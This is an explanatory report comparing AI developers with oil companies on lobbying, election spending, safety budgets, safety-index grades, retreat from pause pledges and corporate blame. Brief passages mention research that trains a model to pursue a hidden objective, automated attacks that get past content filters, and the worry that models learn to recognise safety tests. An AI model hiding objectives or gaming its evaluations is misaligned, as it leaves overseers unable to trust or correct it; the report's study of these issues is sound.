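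The oil industry was divided over cap-and-trade. BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership, a group of companies and environmental organisations that had called for a cap-and-trade law. All three also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against the cap-and-trade bill. BP and ConocoPhillips left the partnership in early 2010, while the Senate was still considering climate legislation.

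### AI companies' lobbyists

OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less on lobbying than the older technology companies. Meta reported $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, compared with $3.64 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the second quarter, Google spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million. Both amounts were typical, since Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, a UA.News summary of reporting by The Verge. But Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby on matters such as competition law and children's online safety, and they do not report their AI lobbying separately.

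The newcomers' spending on lobbying is growing fast. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that OpenAI reached $1 million in a quarter for the first time in early 2026, when Anthropic spent $1.6 million. By the end of September, OpenAI had spent about $3.8 million that year and Anthropic about $5.6 million. The number of lobbyists has grown too. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter. Alphabet employed or hired 111 of them.

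According to Climate Power, fossil-fuel interests spent more than $120 million a year on lobbying Congress, over ten times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a broader measure of AI lobbying, reporting that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure covers AI work for any client, so it is not equivalent to what oil companies spend.

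### What each company asked for

Two of the main questions in Washington are how strictly to regulate AI and whether federal rules should override, or "pre-empt", state rules. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026 that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, whereas Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports states such as New York and California that have passed their own. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that different rules in each state would make compliance difficult, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, says that Google is spending millions to shape California's AI rules.

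The companies lobby partly to get help from the government. Nvidia has lobbied about export controls, which have stopped it from selling its best chips to China and cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. OpenAI has sought protection from antitrust law so that competitors can share information, which could help them coordinate on safety. It has also lobbied on copyright and on cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models. Anthropic has lobbied on chip exports and on a bill to make data-centre developers bear the cost of their electricity. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies lobby as much to win government support as to deter regulation, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

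Anthropic's critics have long suspected that it supports regulation for its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "regulatory capture", in which a law serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it could hardly be meant to harm start-ups.

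On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The outside organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had publicly supported state regulation. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

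The draft weakens the idea that Anthropic wants strict regulation regardless of the consequences. A court would need evidence that a model poses imminent danger, and METR's reviews showed that even invited experts struggle to assess such models. Still, the draft would let the government block models, and a company that wanted no regulation would have had little reason to write it.

ExxonMobil has publicly supported a carbon tax since 2009. In 2021, Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, secretly filmed an Exxon lobbyist, Keith McCoy, saying that a carbon tax was not going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. Darren Woods, the chief executive, apologised and said that McCoy's comments did not represent Exxon's position. Whatever Exxon's intentions were, backing an unlikely tax cost it little. Anthropic has gone further by circulating legislative text and funding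 a group that campaigns for regulation.

### Leading the Future against Public First

That group, Public First, spent much of 2026 fighting a rival, Leading the Future, over the congressional elections. Each is a network of super PACs and related organisations, with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light AI regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. The Brockmans' gifts are personal, and OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the group, although the company's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive it.

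Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei himself gave another $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That condition may matter less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

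The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. One advertisement that technology investors paid for attacked Bores for accepting support from technology billionaires. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35.

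Leading the Future got the election result it wanted, but it is unclear what it gained, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million, according to a syndicated report on NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, later distanced himself from it. Bores said the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

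After June, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. One late exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. She lost in a state that usually votes Republican, after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

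At the time of NDTV Profit's report, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two races undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without it. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. Leading the Future can't be sure that the winners it backed will support its positions. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The group also spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

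### Why the election totals differ

News reports put the cost of this contest at between $37 million and more than $117 million, mostly because they counted at different times and included different spending. CNBC's figures appear in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, and Stan's come from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

| Report | Counted up to | What it covers | Total |
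|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | June 2026 | Both networks, races so far | over $37m |
| Sledge | End of the primaries | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7m |
| UA.News, from CNBC | 20 October | AI groups on both sides, federal candidates | about $78.5m |
| Stan | Election week | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79m |
| NDTV Profit | After the election | Both networks' midterm spending | over $117m |

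The first two totals are lower because they stop earlier. CNBC finds about $58 million in the primaries, against Sledge's $50.7 million, probably because it counts other groups that favour stronger safeguards as well as Public First. In CNBC's figures as UA.News gives them, the amounts for each side add up to only $73 million, which leaves an unexplained gap.

The difference between $79 million and $117 million is harder to explain. The higher total combines two figures from NDTV Profit: at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, the latter provided by Public First itself. It may include spending that a count of House and Senate races leaves out, such as the advertisements for Donalds, or money passed to other committees. The $79 million figure is the better guide to spending on particular congressional candidates, while $117 million is closer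 to the cost of the whole effort.

Donors have promised even larger sums, which often appear in headlines. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but donors can change their minds before paying, as Brockman did. The group finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

Even the highest total leaves out a lot of spending. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics through its own super PACs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state rules, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation,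 Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

The largest omission is Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the election. Musk runs SpaceX, which owns a frontier AI developer, but his political aims go far beyond AI, so counting all his spending as AI money would be misleading. The spending is still relevant to how politicians regulate his company.

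### Both sides want AI

In the midterms, Public First, which supports AI regulation, outspent Leading the Future, which opposes it, according to NDTV Profit's figures. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". No part of the oil industry has funded a network of comparable size to campaign for stricter climate rules in congressional elections. The nearest precedent is the industry's 2009 split over cap-and-trade, but oil companies did not spend tens of millions of dollars on electing supporters of that policy.

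But both AI networks want companies to develop the technology, and they disagree only about how. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI". In a CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered voters said that companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it, while 32 per cent said that development should continue. Neither network campaigned for a pause, so candidates who doubted that anyone should build more powerful AI had to seek help elsewhere. One smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates whom the industry supports. It spent more than $1 million on campaigns against two of them, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

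The oil industry's usual position resembles that of Leading the Future, while the oil companies that supported cap-and-trade in 2009 resemble Anthropic. Those companies accepted a limit on emissions but intended to keep selling oil. A company can sincerely want rules and still prefer ones that leave its business intact. Resistance to restraint therefore varies within each industry. It is a good description of Leading the Future's donors and the American Petroleum Institute, but it applies to Anthropic only on the narrower question of whether anyone should stop it from building frontier AI, where its interests coincide with its rivals'.

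### What spending can't reveal

A lobbying total measures effort. As Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that a company changed any decision, and a company's list of the bills it lobbied on doesn't show which parts of each bill it supported.

High lobbying spending can even be a sign of weakness. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to withdraw its most powerful models and start negotiating. Its lobbying spending reached a record that quarter and again the next. Brulle's figures for climate lobbying also rose and fell as the prospects of legislation changed. Spending totals alone could therefore make companies look most powerful when they had most to fear.

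Low spending can be equally misleading. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, showed that a group with a large reserve can deter other politicians by punishing a few opponents. If a senator drops an AI bill because Leading the Future has $20 million in the bank, that influence will not appear in any filing. Personal access may also matter more than lobbying fees. Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andreessen to advisory positions on AI. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside audits, an agreement that Trump called "morally binding".

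Opponents of a law also need less influence than its supporters. A federal AI bill must pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a presidential veto. Opponents need to stop it at only one of these points, which is consistent with Meng and Rode's finding that companies expecting to lose from Waxman-Markey lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain. Leading the Future may therefore gain more influence per dollar than Public First. However, two-thirds of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear those voters more than the industry's money.

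Researchers could apply Meng and Rode's method to AI if a prediction market attracted enough bets on a major bill. But they would struggle to measure what the frontier developers had at stake, because Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026 and Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and many other businesses.

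## How much do the companies spend on reducing the danger?

How much a company spends on reducing the danger of its own product is one sign of whether it neglects that danger. Oil companies and AI developers both publish some figures, but the two industries count different things, and in each one people disagree about which projects reduce the danger at all.

### What counts as safety spending

The usual measure for oil companies is low-carbon investment, which covers wind and solar farms, biofuels, hydrogen, chargers for electric cars, and carbon capture (trapping CO2 from a power plant or factory and storing it underground). Only some of this spending makes the company's own product less dangerous, as capturing the CO2 from a gas-fired power station does. A wind farm doesn't make oil any less harmful to burn, and it helps the climate only if people use its electricity in place of fossil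 fuel.

Carbon capture is the most disputed form of climate spending. Supporters say that some industries, such as cement, have few other ways to cut their emissions. Critics point out that companies have pumped most of the CO2 captured so far into ageing oilfields to force out more oil, so a company can count a project that raises its oil output as climate spending.

AI developers usually count alignment research (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, and sometimes security against theft as safety work. Much of this also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique as a step towards aligning AI, and it later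 helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for mass-market use. A company could reasonably count its cost as spending on safety or on product development. Security spending also serves both purposes, since it protects models from criminals who could misuse them and from competitors who could profit from them.

Work that reduces the danger is still useful when it also makes money. Plugging a methane leak prevents the same damage whether a company does it to protect the climate or to sell the gas. But in judging whether a company has neglected the danger, spending that brings no commercial return would be better evidence of concern, because the company would do the profitable work anyway. The headline figures in both industries combine both kinds of spending.

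### Oil companies' low-carbon investment

Oil and gas companies invested about $20 billion in clean energy in 2022, or 2.5 per cent of their capital spending, according to *The Oil and Gas Industry in Net Zero Transitions* (2023), a report by the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA). Four European companies, Equinor, TotalEnergies, Shell and BP, made more than 60 per cent of that investment. The IEA estimated that a company wanting to align itself with a 1.5 °C limit on warming would have to put half of its capital spending into clean energy by 2030.

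The oil and gas industry's clean investment rose to around $30 billion in 2023. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* forecasts that the world will invest about $2.2 trillion in renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and similar projects in 2026. If oil and gas companies invested the same amount as in 2023, they would supply 1.4 per cent of that total. They have plenty of capital to redirect. According to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, investment in oil will fall for a third year in a row but still total nearly $500 billion, while natural gas will attract $330 billion, the most in a decade.

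These totals depend on what counts as investment. The IEA's *Tracking energy investment* explains that the agency's figures include carbon capture but leave out research, running costs and mergers. If an oil company buys a solar developer, the company may report a large green investment that the IEA's figures exclude. Excluding it makes sense for climate purposes, because the purchase alone adds no solar panels.

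Marcel Llavero-Pasquina and Antonio Bontempi avoided the accounting problem by counting power stations. In *Oil and gas industry's marginal share of global renewable energy* (Nature Sustainability, 2025), they matched the 250 largest oil and gas producers, which supply 88 per cent of the world's oil and gas, to a database of renewable projects. The companies owned 1.42 per cent of the world's operating renewable capacity. Only a fifth of them owned any, and renewables made up about 0.1 per cent of the energy they produced. The study counts projects by ownership, so it includes wind farms that the companies bought rather than built. It leaves out carbon capture and hydrogen, but these are too small to make the industry a major supplier of clean energy.

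These results refute the claim, common in oil companies' advertising, that the industry is leading the move away from fossil fuels. They are weaker evidence of how much harm a given company does. Suppose one company spends $9 billion a year on new wells and $1 billion on wind farms, while another drills half as much and returns the rest of its money to shareholders. The first company's low-carbon share is 10 per cent and the second's is zero, but the second probably does less harm to the climate.

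### Retreats from climate targets

In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent by 2030. It lowered the target to 25 per cent in 2023, then dropped it in February 2025 and planned to increase production instead. It raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and cut planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, said that BP had gone "too far, too fast". The same month, Equinor dropped its aim of putting half its investment into renewables and low-carbon projects by 2030. Shell had already dropped a 2035 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells.

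ExxonMobil never promised to shrink its oil business, so it had fewer commitments to drop. But in December 2025 it cut its planned low-carbon spending up to 2030 from $30 billion to about $20 billion, citing slow markets and weak government support.

The companies say in their defence that shareholders wanted better returns and customers were still buying oil. Both statements are true, and they explain why a voluntary target is fragile. BP kept its promise only while its managers expected it to be profitable.

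### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic used 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute for safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12 per cent. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

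Anthropic regards both figures as conservative. It counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety research also tends to need fewer chips than training a large model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some of it depends more on skilled people. Its share of compute may therefore understate the effort.

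On the other hand, the 6 per cent is a share of research compute only. The denominator leaves out the chips that serve customers, as well as salaries, buildings and everything else that the company pays for. Anthropic's share prospectus, which gave no figure for safety spending, allows a rough conversion. By the reckoning of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical, and if an hour of safety computing cost as much as any other, then:

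6% × $5.93 billion ≈ $360 million in six months

$360 million ÷ $8.95 billion ≈ 4% of all compute spending

$360 million ÷ $16.29 billion ≈ 2.2% of revenue

The real total would be higher, because it would include researchers' pay and probably the filters that screen customers' conversations. The 6 per cent is not directly comparable with an oil company's low-carbon share, because it is a share of research compute rather than capital spending.

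One week is also a short sample. If a developer uses 100,000 chips for research, 6,000 of them for safety work, the safety share is 6 per cent. If it then starts a training run on another 100,000 chips, the share falls to 3 per cent, even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. A year of weekly figures would show how much such swings matter.

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Counting chips is easier than deciding which ones are used for safety work, and so far Anthropic has made that decision itself. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements from inside the company.

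### What happened to OpenAI's 20 per cent?

OpenAI's experience shows why even a modest disclosure like Anthropic's is useful. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then.

The promise could mean a fifth of those chips throughout the four years, or a fifth of their total output, used at any time. Either way, it was tied to the compute of 2023. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9 in two years, so a fifth of the 2023 amount was only about 2 per cent of the total by the end of 2025.

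The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing sources familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised 20 per cent and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman replied to Leike that the company had much more to do and was committed to doing it. The remaining researchers moved to other teams and safety research at OpenAI continued, but outsiders could not check how much of the promised compute went with them.

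Other disclosures cannot be added up to a spending total. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team wrote in August 2024 that its staff had grown by 39 per cent the year before. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to medical research and "AI resilience", but did not say at the time how much each would get. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, but these would describe failures rather than budgets.

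### Counting papers

When companies don't publish their budgets, researchers can look at their papers instead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It sorted them into nine approaches and considered which approaches the companies had commercial reasons to pursue.

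Three approaches had few or no papers, and the companies were unlikely to gain a stronger incentive to work on them. One was "model organisms" of misalignment, in which researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave in order to study it. The others were safety among many interacting AI systems and designing systems to be safe from the start. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer safety work that also helps their products. But the forecast proved too pessimistic about model organisms. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then challenged other teams to discover it.

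A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, or 12.5 per cent. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias.

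The 12.5 per cent figure is a share of papers and does not measure effort. It covers universities as well as companies, and "reliability" includes work that any software company would do to keep its customers. A paper by two people counts as much as a paper by 50. Secrecy also distorts the count. Companies have commercial reasons to hide their best methods for making models more capable, which makes safety look like a bigger part of their research than it is, but they also have good reasons not to publish the details of their security, which makes it look smaller. Paper counts are more useful for finding neglected topics than for measuring budgets.

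### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes a broader approach and grades companies on their practices. The summer edition, released in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, using weights they chose themselves, and the institute averaged the results.

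| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

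Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and outside testers. The grades make some small differences look larger. OpenAI, which fell from a C+ to a C, missed the higher grade by 0.02 of a point, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05.

Existential safety was the weakest area, with D+ the highest mark. It has four indicators: a company's strategy for the problem, its internal monitoring and controls, its own technical research, and its support for outside research. The panel gave the companies credit for attempts such as Anthropic's filters and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but called these attempts "entirely inadequate". It also objected to relying on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A company might detect a dangerous model and still not know how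 to fix it.

The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also criticised the Chinese companies for leaving existential safety to their government. The Future of Life Institute's indicators did not include safety budgets, so a company could spend heavily on safety and still get an F, or improve its grade at little expense by publishing documents it already had.

The institute is not a neutral examiner. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own projects: whether a company answered its questionnaire, and whether the company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute organised that statement,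 which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met, so a company that disagrees with the ban loses marks for transparency. With 37 indicators in total, this can't explain the low grades, but it could change the grade of a company as close to a boundary as OpenAI. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades secret, so readers cannot tell a unanimous C from an average of Bs and Ds.

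Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the questionnaire. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers. It said that its customers can build in the controls that suit their own use, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies that decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly fair, because the index rewards companies for controlling their users. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since a company that releases its models' weights can still publish a plan for deciding which models are safe to release.

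### Promises to pause

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. The panel called this "moving goalposts".

Anthropic attracted the most criticism because the promise had been central to its reputation. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Nathan Calvin, who criticised Anthropic's handling of its leaked draft bill, objected to this change in a list of complaints that thezvi reprints. He also objected that Anthropic supplemented the policy with a second, weaker framework that has no binding rules for models used only inside the company.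 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in February 2026 that stopping would not help anyone if competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

At almost the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option of a general pause, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support one. Under the conditions described in the institute's full report, several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

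A conditional promise can be sincere, since a joint pause is the better policy if pausing alone would merely hand the lead to a more careless rival. But outsiders could hold the company to its unilateral pledge, whereas for now they cannot enforce a promise that depends on China's agreement. Like BP, the company retreated from its promise when keeping it might have meant losing its position in the market.

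A weaker promise does not always lead to worse behaviour. In August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI delayed its Astra model even though no agreement with its rivals required it to.

### Should companies have to spend a minimum share?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research lagged far behind capabilities research and that the difficult problems would take years to solve.

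Anthropic's 6 per cent is much less than a third, but the two figures measure different things. "Ethical use" covers work on fairness and privacy that Anthropic may not have counted, and a budget includes salaries as well as compute. A third of the compute spending estimated above would have been almost $2 billion in six months, instead of $360 million. Anthropic could afford that, but it might struggle to find enough researchers with good ideas for using the money.

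A legal minimum would also encourage developers to relabel their research. Suppose a developer devotes 6 per cent of its research to safety and another 30 per cent to projects that make models both safer and more useful. It could meet the requirement by counting the second group as safety research, without changing any experiments. A regulator would have to judge thousands of projects, many of them secret, and the people best able to judge them work for the company.

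The more serious weakness is that a share sets no limit on the dangerous part. Compare two developers:

| | Total research | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $1 billion | $60 million (6%) | $940 million |
| Developer B | $6 billion | $2 billion (33%) | $4 billion |

Developer B meets the standard and spends over 30 times as much on safety, but it also spends four times as much on making models more powerful. Whether B is safer depends on whether its safety research can keep up with its models' growing power, and the percentages do not measure this.

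*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes limiting capabilities research directly. In its example, capabilities research falls from 66 per cent of a developer's compute to 20, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. Each company would log every job its chips perform, with details such as the user, the model and the data, and publish how much compute went to capabilities work. Dean and Larsen accept that companies would have strong reasons to cheat and that this basic method would not stop them. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size would matter little when checking a cut from 66 per cent to 20, but it could be too large for checking a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

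The proposal lets a developer profit from the chips it takes away from research, so it should meet less resistance than a spending rule alone. But it still requires deciding which research counts as capabilities work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, is equally hard to classify whether the rule limits capabilities research or sets a minimum for safety research.

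In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues propose waiting for evidence of danger before the government encourages developers to redirect their resources. The government would specify in advance when the automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The writers are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they worry about rules that put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Little would be lost under their plan if the danger never appeared. The plan would fail if nobody recognised the threshold until companies had crossed it, and METR thought Anthropic might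 already have crossed its own early-warning line.

### Results instead of budgets

Some of Anthropic's safety goals concern results rather than spending. One was to do better than its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders to find ways past its filters. Anthropic tested its new approach on eight of the bounty's questions and three generations of filters, 24 combinations in all. It reports that the approach beat the best human attack in 23 of them and matched it in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. The company judged that it had met the goal and removed the goal from its list.

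Outsiders can learn more from this result than from a budget, because a failure would have been visible. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the outcome itself, and finding a hole in a filter improves safety only once someone fixes it. The result also suggests, less reassuringly, that each of the three generations of filters had weaknesses that people had taken weeks to find or had missed.

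Progress in reducing the danger is far easier to measure at oil companies than at AI developers. Anyone who doubts BP's low-carbon spending can look instead at how much oil and gas the company sells, because each tonne of CO2 does about the same harm. Doubling an AI developer's safety budget may produce a solution, or it may produce a set of tests that the next model learns to recognise. High spending is therefore poor evidence of safety, though low spending is reasonable evidence of neglect, especially at a company that warns of extinction.

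## Can a company be blamed for a catastrophe that has not happened?

Saying that a company neglects a danger is a moral criticism, and there are two reasons to doubt that it makes sense. First, a company is not a person, so perhaps only the people inside it can deserve blame. Second, perhaps a company can't be blamed for a catastrophe it has risked but not caused. The first doubt applies equally to ExxonMobil and OpenAI, but the second applies mainly to AI developers, because fossil fuels have already done a great deal of damage.

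### How a company makes up its mind

In 1979 the American philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can be a moral agent in its own right. He based this on the corporation's "internal decision structure", his term for the organisation chart, which shows who answers to whom, and the rules and policies that determine which decisions count as the company's. When a board votes under those rules to open an oilfield, the directors' separate acts become a single act of the company. The company's reason can differ from theirs. One director may vote yes to please the chair and another to protect a bonus, but the company opens the field because its policy is to replace the reserves it uses up. French concluded that companies have intentions of their own and can deserve blame for acting on them.

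*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) sets three conditions for holding any agent responsible, human or not. The agent must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on that judgement, it must have the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and it must have a real choice. Christian List, who developed this account with Philip Pettit, thinks that a well-organised company can meet all three conditions but a crowd in a stampede cannot. The large oil companies and AI developers are good candidates. Exxon had its own climate scientists, Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models, and OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a developer can choose a safer course even in a race.

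List and Pettit argue that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. If so, a company's "judgement" is more than shorthand for what most of its directors think. List's example is a court with three judges, but the same thing could happen on a company's board. Suppose an AI developer's rules allow it to release a model only if the safety tests are reliable, the model is secure against theft and the filters against misuse work. Three directors vote on each question separately, and the company follows the majority.

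| | Tests reliable? | Secure against theft? | Filters work? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each director believes that a different condition fails, so all three think that releasing the model would be wrong. Yet every condition passes by two votes to one, and the company releases it. In general, a democratic group can't always follow the majority on each of several connected questions and still hold consistent views. List concludes that there is no general way to divide a group's responsibility among its members.

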